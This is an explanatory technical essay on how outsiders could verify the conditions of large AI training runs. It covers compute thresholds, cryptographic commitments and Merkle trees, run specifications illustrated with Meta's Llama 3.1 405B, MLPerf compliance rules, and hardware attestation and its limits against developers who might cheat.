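# Verifying the Conditions of Large AI Training Runs

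## What is checked, for whom, and against what kind of cheating

In a large AI training run, thousands of specialised chips work together for weeks or months to produce one AI model. Developers carry out these runs in data centres they own or rent, and outsiders usually know only what the developer tells them. Verifying a run means giving outsiders evidence of what ran, on which machines and with how much computation, in a form they can check without trusting the developer. Most of the research on this dates from 2023 or later, and it borrows heavily from cryptography and nuclear arms control.

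### What happens in a training run

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, its *weights*, and the code that uses them to predict how a text continues. Training begins with random weights and improves them little by little. In each *training step*, the chips run the model on a *batch*, which is a slice of the training data. They measure the error in its predictions and calculate what small change to each weight would have reduced it. Together, these changes form the *gradient*. An *optimiser*, the rule that turns gradients into updates, then adjusts all the weights, and the next step begins with a new batch.

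Most optimisers also keep running averages of earlier gradients, typically two extra numbers per weight. Somebody who has the weights but not this *optimiser state* cannot continue the run as it would have gone. Training also involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Computers generate these choices from a starting number, the *random seed*, and the same seed produces the same choices.

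Chips fail during training runs that last months, so developers regularly save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights, the optimiser state and whatever else they need to resume. Checkpoints are also useful to an outsider, who can load one, repeat the training steps that followed and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

No single chip can hold a large model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model whose training run is unusually well documented, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes. The NVIDIA H100 chips that Meta used have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so the weights alone need at least eleven chips, and gradients and optimiser state take up more memory. Developers therefore split the weights into *shards*, put a shard on each chip, and run many copies of this arrangement in parallel on different parts of the batch.

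An inspector who examines one chip finds only a shard of the model's weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and detailed proposal for monitoring training, points out that a shard is useless on its own, since the inspector doesn't know the other shards or even how many there are. But it is also a nearly unique product of the run's data, seed and other settings. Shavit calls the full record of data, settings and intermediate checkpoints the *training transcript*. The settings must be quite complete to replay a run. *OVIG* (2026), a method for checking outsourced training, includes in them the starting checkpoint, the batch schedule, the optimiser and its update rule, the randomness and the numerical configuration.

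### Rules that rest on self-reporting

The EU's AI Act already attaches legal consequences to a number that outsiders cannot check. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a chip). The July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page still includes that threshold. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider itself must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, and must supply supporting information. That information includes the provider's compute estimate and how it was made, according to the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody reported, but only after becoming aware of it.

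Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, conclude that enforcement of such thresholds rests on self-reporting because no technical means of verifying training exists. They propose one themselves, so they have some interest in saying that none exists yet, but the notification procedure supports their conclusion.

A second demand arose in 2026, for ways to check that developers are slowing down. In August Perrigo described a small group of engineers working on the technology for this (*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, 2026). A month later Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace and for third-party evaluators (Constantin, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, 2026). Lifland (*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*,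 2026) then argued that nearly every proposal for pacing AI development, short of switching off the chips, needs companies to report how much of their computing goes to AI research, to safety research and to serving customers, and needs outside auditors to check the reports. He reasons that a company can otherwise get around almost any limit on research inputs by using computing that nobody effectively monitors.

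*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a reporting scheme in which companies log the chip-hours of each workload. Dean and Larsen concede that the baseline version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would create strong pressure to cheat. This seems right, since a log that works well for voluntary reporting may fail once a rule gives someone a reason to falsify it. They think additional measures could reduce the error to about 6% even under that pressure, but this is an estimate, not a result from a working system.

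### Four kinds of claim

The claims that an outsider may want checked fall into four kinds, and evidence for one often says little about the others.

- Hardware state: which chips took part, how many there were, how they were connected, and what firmware and software they ran.
- Compute used: how many FLOP the run took, for example whether it stayed below 10^25.
- Run parameters and data: which model, settings and training data went in, and whether these produced the weights that the developer presents.
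- Completeness: that the developer has left nothing out, neither a second run on the declared chips nor a data centre that it never declared.

A single rule can require several of these. One of Shavit's examples caps the score on a chosen test for any model trained to write code by reinforcement learning (training by reward) with more than a set number of FLOP. To apply this rule, a verifier needs the amount of compute, the training method, the finished weights, and some assurance that the run produced those weights.

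A check that detects one kind of cheating can miss another. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines whether an outsider can detect hidden computation from a data centre's electricity use. The analysis has to assume that the declared computation ran, because a power meter alone cannot confirm this. Repeating part of the run can test the declared computation, but even a perfect match cannot reveal a different run in another building.

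*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work along similar lines. The verifier must establish that declared uses of computing are accurate, that those uses obey the rules, that declared clusters have no undeclared uses, and that no undeclared clusters exist. A party that wants to hide a violation will choose the kind least likely to be caught. So if a regime would detect 95% of violations on three of the four and 20% on the last, its real detection rate is close to 20%. Baker and colleagues add that this is an approximation, since a prover could also spread small violations over several places.

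Not every purpose needs all four kinds. A developer who only wants to show that a particular model came from a particular dataset doesn't need to rule out hidden data centres. A promise *not* to train something is much harder to check, because the check then depends mostly on completeness.

### Who checks whom

In computer science, a *prover* makes a claim and tries to demonstrate it, and a *verifier* checks it. Here the prover is whoever runs the training, and the verifier may be an auditor, a regulator or another state. Which evidence is sufficient depends on how much the two distrust each other.

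Distrust is lowest between a company and an auditor it hires. In December 2026 the signatories of the US administration's AI accord, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Such an auditor works with the company's consent and can ask for logs and interviews. It can often trust the data from the company's machines and look mainly for mistakes and flattering accounting. The weakness is that the company chooses and pays the auditor.

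A regulator has less reason to expect goodwill, because a company facing a costly rule has a motive to distort or hide the facts. But the regulator also has more power. Shavit notes that governments can impose civil and criminal penalties and often require firms to keep records that prove compliance, as they do for financial transactions. The regulator can also usually get help from parties with no stake in the deception, such as the chip maker.

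In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya makes worst-case assumptions about verification between rival states. The prover is a government working with all its domestic companies, including any chipmakers. The verifier is a similar alliance that wants to use the inspections to steal the prover's weights, code and data. Neither side will rely on advanced chips made by the other. Cankaya still wants the checking equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, because he expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on it.

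Rival states have agreed to inspections before. Under the START treaties, Shavit notes, Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in return for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. It is less clear whether AI agreements can follow this precedent, though *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could verify many of them without speculative advances in technology. Training runs are harder to inspect than missiles in one respect, because an inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, whereas the obvious way to check a training run is to read the files that the prover most wants to protect.

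### The covert adversary

A system in which cheating is impossible is an unrealistic goal. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell, suggests a more modest one. Cryptographers had mostly designed for two kinds of opponent: a semi-honest one, who follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should, and a malicious one, who may do anything. Designing only for the semi-honest opponent gives weak protection, while protecting against the malicious one is inefficient. Aumann and Lindell added the *covert adversary*, who will break any rule but does not want to be caught. They had in mind businesses, politicians and diplomats, for whom exposure would be damaging.

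The protocol guarantees that any attempt to cheat will be detected with a probability of at least ε (epsilon), called the deterrence factor, so some cheating may still succeed. In the basic version, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation, and a random choice decides which copy it must open for inspection. If it has tampered with one of them, it gets caught half the time, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, ε rises to 9/10.

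Aumann and Lindell describe the weighing of risk against benefit only in words. Cankaya turns it into a condition for deterrence:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating

A verifier can deter cheating by checking a random sample of a training run. Suppose a prover records its run in 1,000 segments and falsifies ten of them, and the verifier checks 100 segments at random. The chance that all ten false segments escape is about 0.9^10, or 35%, so the verifier catches the prover about 65% of the time. Cheating is then not worthwhile if the loss from being caught is more than about one and a half times the gain. If only one segment is false, the chance of detection falls to 10%, and the loss must be more than ten times the gain. Sampling is therefore much better at deterring large frauds than small ones. Repeated checks help because the prover has to escape detection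 every time. With a 10% chance of detection each month, the chance of being caught within a year is 72%.

Any term in the condition can cause it to fail. The chance of detection falls if the prover can secretly rehearse its methods on a copy of the monitoring equipment, which Cankaya expects a state to do. The consequences of being caught are milder if the prover can blame a mismatch on a malfunction. A state might also accept exposure if the gain were large enough, such as a decisive military lead. The model also assumes that the prover wants to appear compliant. A prover that shuts out the inspectors is no longer acting covertly, and Shavit would treat the refusal as an indication of guilt, as in a financial audit.

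### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

Random checks only work if the prover fixes its records before it learns which ones the verifier will choose. Otherwise, it could alter just the chosen segments to hide cheating. The prover cannot hand over all its records in advance because they contain its secrets, but it can send hashes, which commit it to the records without revealing them.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, the file's *hash*. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to an unknown file, or to find two files with the same hash (a collision). Most verification schemes depend on this. *Training Witnesses* (2026), for example, assumes a malicious trainer who has full user-level control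 of the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage, but cannot find collisions.

A prover makes a *commitment* to a file by publishing its hash. The verifier cannot read the file from the hash, but the prover can no longer swap the file, because a different one would not match. If the file holds only a single setting with a few plausible values, the verifier could hash each value and see which one matches. To prevent this, the prover adds a long random string to the file before hashing it and discloses the string only when it opens the commitment.

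A run produces far too many items to publish a separate hash for each. A *Merkle tree* commits to all of them with one hash. Take four checkpoints, C1 to C4, and write H for the hash function:

```
                root = H(h12, h34)
               /                  \
      h12 = H(h1, h2)        h34 = H(h3, h4)
       /          \           /          \
  h1 = H(C1)  h2 = H(C2)  h3 = H(C3)  h4 = H(C4)
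```

The prover publishes only the root. Later the verifier asks for C3. The prover hands over C3 along with two hashes, h4 and h12. The verifier hashes C3 to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the published root. If they match, C3 is the checkpoint that the prover committed to, and C1, C2 and C4 have stayed private. With about a million items, revealing one takes only 20 accompanying hashes.

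However, hashing cannot show that a record is true, because a prover can commit to an invented checkpoint as easily as to a real one. The commitment only stops the prover from changing the record later. Some proposals therefore take the hashing out of the prover's control. In Shavit's scheme, firmware on the chip hashes the weight shard in memory at random moments, and the prover must later produce a training transcript that accounts for it. In Cankaya's scheme, devices on the network cables record the traffic between machines, and the verifier receives signed hashes of it while the data stay with the prover.

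## Writing the specification before the run starts

Before training begins, the prover can write a *run specification* and commit to it by publishing its hash. The specification describes the planned model, data, settings, software and hardware, and sets limits the run must stay within. The verifier later compares the run's records with the specification. Without one, the prover could describe the run afterwards in whatever way suited it.

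Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is again the example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the model's 405 billion weights on 15.6 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words), using about 3.8×10^25 FLOP and up to 16,384 H100 chips. These figures cover *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Post-training*, in which Meta taught the model to follow instructions, came afterwards and would need its own specification.

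### What the specification contains

The specification starts with the model's architecture, which covers its layers, their sizes and the operations in each. Without this information, the verifier cannot repeat a training step or calculate how much arithmetic one takes, and the prover could pass off a large model as a small one. Peigné and colleagues have drafted a template in which the prover lists every operation in a complete training step. Their checking program would reject any operation that has no entry in the template.

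The template also covers number formats. Meta's chips worked mainly in BF16, which stores a number in 16 bits, but added up gradients in the more precise 32-bit format FP32. The two formats round differently, so a verifier who repeats a step in the wrong one gets slightly different weights and cannot tell whether the difference comes from rounding or from a small manipulation. Even within one format, the order of additions affects the rounding, so the template includes that order too.

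Meta began with batches of 4 million tokens, doubled them after 252 million tokens and doubled them again after 2.87 trillion. A verifier can calculate from these figures that training on 15.6 trillion tokens takes roughly 1.15 million steps. If the prover leaves out the batch size, the verifier doesn't know how many steps to expect or which data belong to which step. Meta also changed the *learning rate*, which sets how far each update moves the weights, raising it steadily over the first 8,000 steps and then lowering it along a curve planned for 1.2 million steps. If the prover leaves out this schedule, a verifier who repeats part of the run has to accept whatever learning rate the prover gives at that moment.

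The specification needs to include the data's cleaning rules as well as their sources, because developers with different rules would get different data sets from the same web pages. As one of many cleaning steps, Meta removed lines that appeared more than six times in each group of 30 million documents. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a manifest that ties the data to their sources, hashes of the cleaning code, and rules about which data are eligible.

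The verifier also needs the order of the data to rebuild a batch. *OVIG* hashes each record together with its position, so rearranging the records changes the Merkle root. The prover can also draw the batches from a seed that the verifier knows. If the selection has to stay secret, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* replaces the shared seed with a cryptographic proof that each example belongs to the committed data.

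If the specification omits the random seeds, nobody can reproduce the run. The omission also allows a more serious fraud, in which a prover starts from weights it has already trained elsewhere and calls them random, keeping the earlier computation out of the total. Shavit mentions limiting provers to a set of valid starting weights. If the specification contains the seed and the rule for generating the weights, the verifier can generate them itself and compare.

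The specification must also describe how the chips exchange results and add them up. Meta split each layer's weights among eight chips, divided the layers into 16 groups and, in the main configuration, ran 128 copies of this arrangement (8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips). A different pattern can change the order of additions and hence the rounding. It also produces different network traffic, so a verifier who doesn't know the pattern has nothing to compare the recorded traffic with.

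The document should list the software versions and the chip model, because a change in either can replace the matrix multiplication routine with one that adds numbers in a different order. It should also list the number of chips, which gives the verifier a rough check on the compute claim, since each chip can do only a limited amount of arithmetic in a day.

The last two items are a compute ceiling and a list of permitted deviations. The ceiling defines when the run has gone on too long. It needs some margin for steps that the chips repeat after a failure, but even a small percentage of a huge run is a lot of computing. Meta used almost 50 times as much compute for this model as for the largest Llama 2, so a 5% margin would be enough to train that older model twice. If the specification permits no deviations, every restart after a broken chip counts as a violation, and the verifier soon gets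 used to ignoring violations.

A specification for Meta's run might look like this. The ceiling and the permitted deviations are illustrative, and the other figures come from Meta.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Architecture | 405 billion weights; 126 layers; layer width 16,384; 128 attention heads; vocabulary of 128,000 tokens |
| Number formats | BF16; FP32 for adding up gradients |
| Batch size | 4 million tokens; 8 million after 252 million tokens; 16 million after 2.87 trillion |
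| Learning rate | Up to 8×10^-5 over 8,000 steps, then down to 8×10^-7 over 1.2 million; to zero in the final phase |
| Data and order | 15.6 trillion tokens, about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code, 8% multilingual; Merkle root and order: prover to supply |
| Seeds | Starting weights and data order: prover to supply |
| Communication | Layers split 8 ways, model split into 16 groups, 128 copies; separate entries for other phases |
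| Software | PyTorch and NCCLX, Meta's communication library; exact versions: prover to supply |
| Hardware | Up to 16,384 H100 chips with 80 GB each, eight per server |
| Compute ceiling | 4.0×10^25 FLOP, including repeated steps |
| Permitted deviations | Restart from the latest checkpoint; replacement of a failed chip by the same model; at most 1,000 skipped batches |

Some figures in Meta's paper, which was not written as a specification, would fail an automatic check. The paper gives the length of the final phase, in which the learning rate falls to zero, as 40 million tokens. With 16 million tokens per batch, that is fewer than three steps. Meta used 40 billion tokens for the same procedure in an experiment with a smaller model, so "million" is probably a slip. The paper also describes a batch as "8M sequences of 8,192 tokens", although its other figures imply 8 million tokens in total.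 Readers can easily correct such slips, but in a specification they would cause false alarms or give a cheater an excuse.

A machine-readable template would catch many of them. It would also need to match the code that actually runs, and Peigné and colleagues list automatically converting training code into their template as an unsolved problem.

### The commitment and the advance claims

Peigné and colleagues combine the parts into one hash, which the prover publishes before training:

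```
h_commit = H( H(arch_spec) ‖ R(W0) ‖ R(dataset) ‖ H(ex_ante_claims) )
```

Here *arch_spec* is the completed template, *W0* stands for the starting weights, and *ex_ante_claims* is a list of promises about the run. H is a hash function, R gives a Merkle root, and the sign ‖ joins the values end to end. The parties must agree on the order, because a different order gives a different hash. (The basic version of the formula, without the claims, has the data set before the weights.)

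As with a Merkle tree, the prover can open one part, such as the claims, and keep the rest secret. It only has to hand over the other three values along with the list.

The prover shows the auditor only a hash of the template and the Merkle roots of the weights and data. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders could still infer the model's number of layers and approximate scale, but note that regulators already require developers to disclose these.

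The limits in the claims are public and can cover compute (total FLOP, tokens or chip-hours), procedure (such as the absence of reinforcement learning) or data (such as a cap on the share of the data that a public classifier flags). The prover can open the list at the start or reveal individual claims on request.

Peigné and colleagues describe the published hash as a declaration of intent until a cryptographic proof ties it to a real training step. They want further proofs to enforce the claims during the run.

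### Full prescription or a few limits

A regulator could ask for the full specification or only a few limits, such as a maximum of 5×10^25 FLOP and no reinforcement learning. A full specification lets the verifier repeat any step and notice any departure. But it contains some of the developer's most valuable secrets, and it goes out of date whenever an engineer changes a setting. Limits reveal much less and can stay the same throughout the run. They are also closer to what a law is likely to require, since regulators have little reason to care about details like the learning rate.

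A verifier cannot check a limit without more detailed evidence. To confirm the FLOP total, it needs the model's size and the number of steps, or a proof based on them. Combining a private specification with public limits, as Peigné and colleagues do, therefore seems better than using only one.

Limits also need careful definitions. In post-training, Meta typically had the model write between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, used a second model to pick the best one, and trained on that. Meta distinguished this method from reinforcement learning, which it considered less stable and harder to scale. A regulator worried about training by reward might disagree, because the second model's scores determine what the first model learns. A promise of "no reinforcement learning" is hard to enforce unless the parties agree beforehand whether it covers such cases. The promise also applies only to the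 run it was attached to, so a developer could keep it in pre-training and then use reinforcement learning in a later run.

### Changes during the run

Large runs do not go entirely to plan. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta's run stopped 466 times in one 54-day period, or between eight and nine times a day. Of these interruptions, 419 were unexpected, and Meta traced about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The other 47 were planned, for things like firmware upgrades and changes to the configuration or data set. Automatic systems handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three required significant work from engineers.

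The specification can permit restarts in advance, provided that the prover logs the step, the checkpoint it loaded and any chips it replaced. Requiring the verifier to approve every restart would slow training severely. A clean restart restores the weights, the optimiser state, the position in the data and the state of the random number generators. Training should then continue as it would have without the interruption, and the verifier can test this by repeating the steps around the restart.

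Other changes do alter the result. During training, Meta raised the share of non-English and mathematical text, reduced the share of data it had come to consider poor, and added more recent web pages in the later stages. These are ordinary engineering decisions. But the formula above has a single root for the data set, fixed before training, so it cannot cover web pages the developer collects later.

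A dated amendment can record a change to the specification during the run. It contains the old and new values, the first step affected, the reason, and a root for any new data. It also contains the hash of the previous version, which links the versions in a chain. The prover sends the amendment's hash to the verifier before running the first affected step, and the verifier records the time. To check step 700,000, the verifier uses the version in force at that step. The date has to come from the verifier or a public ledger, because a prover that could backdate amendments could write one to explain away any mismatch.

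The model's error sometimes jumps during training, and developers may respond by returning to an earlier checkpoint, skipping the batches around the jump or lowering the learning rate. Meta saw few such jumps and did not need to intervene, but a specification should allow for such changes. Suppose the error jumps at step 600,000. The engineers go back to step 599,000, skip 300 batches and halve the learning rate for the next 2,000 steps. They amend the specification to list the skipped batches and the new rates, and the verifier can repeat the new steps from the old checkpoint.

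The 1,000 abandoned steps still count towards the compute ceiling, and the prover must keep their records. Otherwise it could run something else on the chips and report the time as a failed attempt. Skipping also needs a limit, because a prover that could skip data freely might commit to a broad data set and then train only on the part it wanted.

Some changes don't need an amendment if the specification contains a rule for them. Meta increased the length of text the model could handle in six stages, and used two tests to judge whether the model had adapted to each new length. Nobody could have known the exact steps in advance, but the prover can commit to the tests and log the results. Meta also averaged several checkpoints to produce the final pre-trained model. If the specification omitted this, an honest developer's finished weights might match none of its checkpoints.

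The public claims should be harder to change than the settings. The prover should only have to give notice before using a new learning rate, but it should need the verifier's consent to raise the compute ceiling, because a ceiling it could raise on its own would not limit it.

### MLPerf Training as existing practice

Companies already train models under detailed rules in MLPerf Training, a benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons, where they compete to train a given model to a given quality in the shortest time. AMD and ASUS took part in the June 2026 round, and both comment on their results in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026). A year earlier, MLCommons (2025) introduced a benchmark based on Llama 3.1 405B. Its reference code stays close to Meta's settings, according to MLCommons' *About MLPerf Training*, but starts from a checkpoint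 instead of random weights.

MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* explains that competitors in the "closed" division must use the same model as the reference code. Dell Technologies, a participant, adds that the data preparation, training method and target quality must match too. In the benchmark based on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, MLCommons lets competitors adjust three settings: the batch size, the learning rate and the number of warm-up samples, over which the learning rate rises.

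The MLPerf submission rules for round v4.0 also require each competitor to describe its system in a standard file, which lists the number of machines, the model, number and memory of the chips, their connections, the operating system and the software versions. Competitors must submit code that lets a reviewer check how they prepared and ordered the data, set the starting weights and chose the other settings. A run specification contains many of the same items.

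The training program writes its settings to a log, and an automatic checker tests them. One rule sets the number of steps over which the learning rate must fall:

```
decay steps = ceil(1,200,000 × 1,152 / batch size) − warm-up steps
```

The batch size is the number of text sequences per step, and "ceil" means rounding up. With larger batches the schedule has fewer steps, so it covers about the same amount of data. Hong, in *llama 3.1 405b compliance checker issue*, reported a run with a batch size of 1,008 and 9,143 warm-up steps. The formula gives 1,362,286, but the log contained 1,362,287, so the checker failed the run. This was rather strict, but a formula like this is a good model for permitted deviations because it gives the prover some freedom without leaving the verifier in doubt about what is allowed.

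The log could be wrong, so MLPerf also checks how quickly the model learns. Submissions must match the "reference convergence points", which describe how quickly the reference code reaches the target quality. If a model learns much faster than the reference, the run may have used different data or a different method, even if every setting in its log is correct.

Each submitter must then review at least one competitor's submission, and all submitters can see the results and code before publication. They have about a week to file objections, each citing the offending lines of code and the rule they break. A committee that includes the submitters decides by consensus or, failing that, by vote. If it rejects a correction, it can ask for the entry to be withdrawn or moved to the less restrictive "open" division.

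This probably works well for a race, where each company gains by exposing a rival's unfair advantage. It is much weaker against a determined cheater. The logs come from the competitor's own software, and a dishonest team in Hong's position could have passed the check by changing one digit in a text file. Competitors submit their code and logs after the run without committing to them beforehand, and the rules let them adopt a rival's settings during the review. The convergence test would catch some false logs, but not a false account of the hardware.

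*MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) lets auditors examine anything they find suspicious, but it applies to a separate benchmark for running finished models. Reviewers for MLPerf Training also have no reason to ask what else a company trained that month. And the review depends on rivals reading the code, which a developer of a leading model would be unlikely to allow for its own training run.

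## Establishing the state of the hardware

The run specification lists the chips, their software and the connections between them. Before training starts and at intervals during it, the verifier has to check whether the installed machines match this list and calculate correctly. The verifier can check the identity of each chip first, then the firmware and drivers, and then the network and the physical health of the machines.

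### Chip identity

A printed serial number is easy to copy, so a secret key inside the chip is better evidence of identity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips, reports that NVIDIA burns such a key into each H100 during manufacture. The verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns a signature that only the holder of the key could produce. For Meta's run, the verifier would expect signatures from 16,384 different keys. The chips should all answer at about the same time. Otherwise, the prover could move some of them to another building and have them counted twice.

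The keys are more informative if a registry records who bought each chip. Ansari thinks governments could set one up in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make advanced chips in 2023.

The time a chip takes to return a signature limits how far it can be from the server that sent the challenge. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away, because the signal has to make a round trip. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen such servers would cost under $1 million over several years. Such a network could often establish which country a chip is in, but not which building.

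### Attestation step by step

*Firmware* is the low-level software that starts and controls a device, and a *driver* is the program that lets the rest of the computer use it. Some verification schemes depend directly on the firmware. In Shavit's proposal, the firmware hashes the weights at random moments, but the hashes are useless if the prover has installed different firmware that hashes something else.

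Attestation lets a chip produce a signed statement of what it has loaded. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes the parts of the process, which work together as follows:

1. The maker puts a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. In practice, this key certifies a second one, which signs the reports.
2. When the power comes on, the chip runs a small program from read-only memory. This program hashes the next layer of software before starting it, that layer hashes the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. The hashes are called *measurements*, and the chip combines them in a protected register.
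3. The verifier sends a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs a report containing the measurements, the firmware versions and the nonce.
5. The verifier checks the signature, the certificates and the nonce. It then compares the measurements with reference values: the maker's published hashes for the firmware, and the hashes in the run specification for the developer's own software.

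The register in step 2 works like a chain. Software cannot write a value into it directly, and can only extend it:

```
new value = H( old value ‖ H(next layer) )
```

If the prover changes one layer, the final value changes too. A malicious program that loads late in the sequence cannot erase the record of what loaded before it. Many chips also have *secure boot*, which blocks firmware from starting unless the maker has signed it. Measurement leaves a record that an outsider can check, but it doesn't block anything.

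The nonce prevents the prover from saving a good report in January and sending it again in June. The verifier should also ask for a new report after every restart. Meta's run restarted several times a day, sometimes after a firmware upgrade, so a report from the first day would soon have been out of date.

Upgrades cause a further difficulty. Gloria Z argues that verifiers should treat older firmware versions as insecure as soon as a flaw in them is patched. A developer whose specification fixes one version for three months would then have to choose between security and compliance. It seems better to list security updates among the permitted deviations, with a new attestation after each.

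### What current accelerators can attest

Attestation is usually part of a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from other software, including the machine operator's. Chip makers sell this as *confidential computing*, mainly to cloud customers who don't want the cloud company to see their data. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), encrypt its memory, and measure what it loads at launch.

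AI accelerators now have similar features. The H100 has the fixed key, secure boot and signed reports on its firmware. A TEE on the server's main processor checks those reports. Gloria Z adds that the two processors can encrypt the connection between them and combine their reports. Both reports are necessary because the accelerator's driver runs on the main processor and the accelerator's report covers only its firmware.

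A cluster is much harder to cover. Petrie and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, found that confidential computing on accelerators did not yet support jobs spread over several chips. NVIDIA had indicated that a later generation would support them, so this limit may not apply to its newest products. However, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the organisers' account of a May 2026 meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, still describes current implementations as typically unsuitable for practical large-scale training.

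This matters more for evidence about the training itself than for an inventory of the hardware. For an inventory, each chip only needs to sign a report of its own identity and firmware, and the verifier can add up the reports. Meta's 16,384 chips sat in 2,048 servers, and a separate report from each server would not show that they were all working on the declared run. To show that, the servers would have to check each other's reports before exchanging data, and the protection would have to extend to the traffic between them.

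### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report shows which code a machine loaded, but not that the code is harmless, because a verifier who has never examined a program can't tell from its hash what it does. Somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the file that the chip measured. Confirming the match is easiest with a *reproducible build*, where anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Gloria Z notes that reproducible builds are not yet normal practice, and that AI software tends to be complex and secret.

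The measurements can also miss settings that the operator supplies at launch. A program's behaviour may depend on these settings, so if the chip doesn't measure them, two very different runs can produce the same report. The security firm Trail of Bits stressed this kind of gap when it audited WhatsApp's confidential-computing design. Measurements at launch also can't rule out later changes, since a flaw in the operating system could let someone alter the software while it is running.

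A report also does not cover everything running on the same machine. An operator can start a second virtual machine beside the attested one, and neither can detect the other. Gloria Z estimates that an operator who diverts 1% of the capacity of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, could complete 10^24 FLOP of hidden work in about 100 days. Chips that the developer never declared send no reports, so the verifier needs other methods to find them.

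All of this assumes that the chip's maker is honest. Whoever controls the maker's certificate keys can produce a valid report for a chip that does not exist. A company's auditor can probably accept this risk, since NVIDIA has little reason to help one customer deceive an auditor. The risk is serious for verification between the United States and China, because one side would have to rely on keys controlled by the other side's companies.

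### Network layout

Attestation covers chips but not the cables between them. Meta's paper on Llama 3 describes a cluster of 24,576 chips in one building, with 16 chips in each rack, 192 racks in a group and eight groups. The training run used at most 16,384 of them, which left over 8,000 others on the same network. A verifier who examined only the chips declared for the run would not know what the others were doing.

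The verifier can ask for the cabling plan and compare it with lists from the network switches, which can usually identify the device at the other end of each cable. Since the prover owns the switches, an inspector should also trace a random sample of cables by hand. Test transfers can also check the network's layout. Meta's network had less capacity between the groups than within them, and measured speeds should show this difference. Switches and network cards run their own firmware, so they need attestation as well.

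### Physical health and silent data corruption

Most hardware faults stop the program or raise an error. In *silent data corruption*, a faulty chip returns a wrong result without raising an error, and training continues with it. Because the chips add their gradients together, a single wrong value can reach every copy of the model within one step.

Over the 54 days that Meta documented, it attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. With 16,384 chips, that is one per 147,000 chip-days, or about one every 400 years for a single chip. Meta could count only the cases it noticed, so the true rate may well be higher. If this rate is roughly right, a verifier who repeats one day's work of 1,000 chips has less than a 1% chance of encountering such an error. The rate also varies widely between chips, because a few defective ones tend to cause repeated errors while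 most cause none.

An acceptance test can find many defective chips before they join the run. Every chip performs the same long calculation, and the operator compares the results bit by bit with a known answer. The test should run for hours at full load, because some faults appear only at high temperatures or with particular numbers. If the verifier chooses the inputs at the last moment, the prover cannot prepare the answers in advance. The test also measures each chip's speed. A chip that is much too slow may be damaged, busy with other work, or not the declared model.

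During the run, there is a cheap check for matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in training. Suppose a chip multiplies the matrices A and B to get C. Then this must hold:

```
(sum of the rows of A) × B = sum of the rows of C
```

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, while checking the result takes only about 4n². With n at 16,384, the width of Llama's layers, the check adds about 0.01% to the arithmetic, although moving the extra data makes the actual overhead somewhat higher. Rounding causes small differences between the two sides even on a healthy chip, so the check must tolerate them and will miss very small errors.

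Operators can also compare copies of the model. If each copy updates its own weights, all the copies should have the same hash after every step, and a chip that makes a mistake in the update will produce a different one. But if a chip makes a mistake earlier, while calculating its gradient, the error goes into the shared total and reaches every copy, so the hashes still match. To find the error, someone has to repeat the step on other chips. Both sides should keep the test results, which may later help distinguish an innocent fault from cheating.

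### When the owner may tamper with the machines

An owner with physical access to a chip may be able to defeat its attestation. Chipmakers designed the current features to protect cloud customers from each other and from the cloud company's software, not to protect a chip from the company that owns it.

Ansari divides the possible cheaters into three groups. Companies that want to avoid costs or reporting duties would mostly try software methods, which existing protections can in principle stop. Well-funded non-state groups could attack some chips physically. States have the best laboratories, but even they could hardly alter thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari is more worried that a state would plant a weakness in the design or at the factory, because every chip would then contain it.

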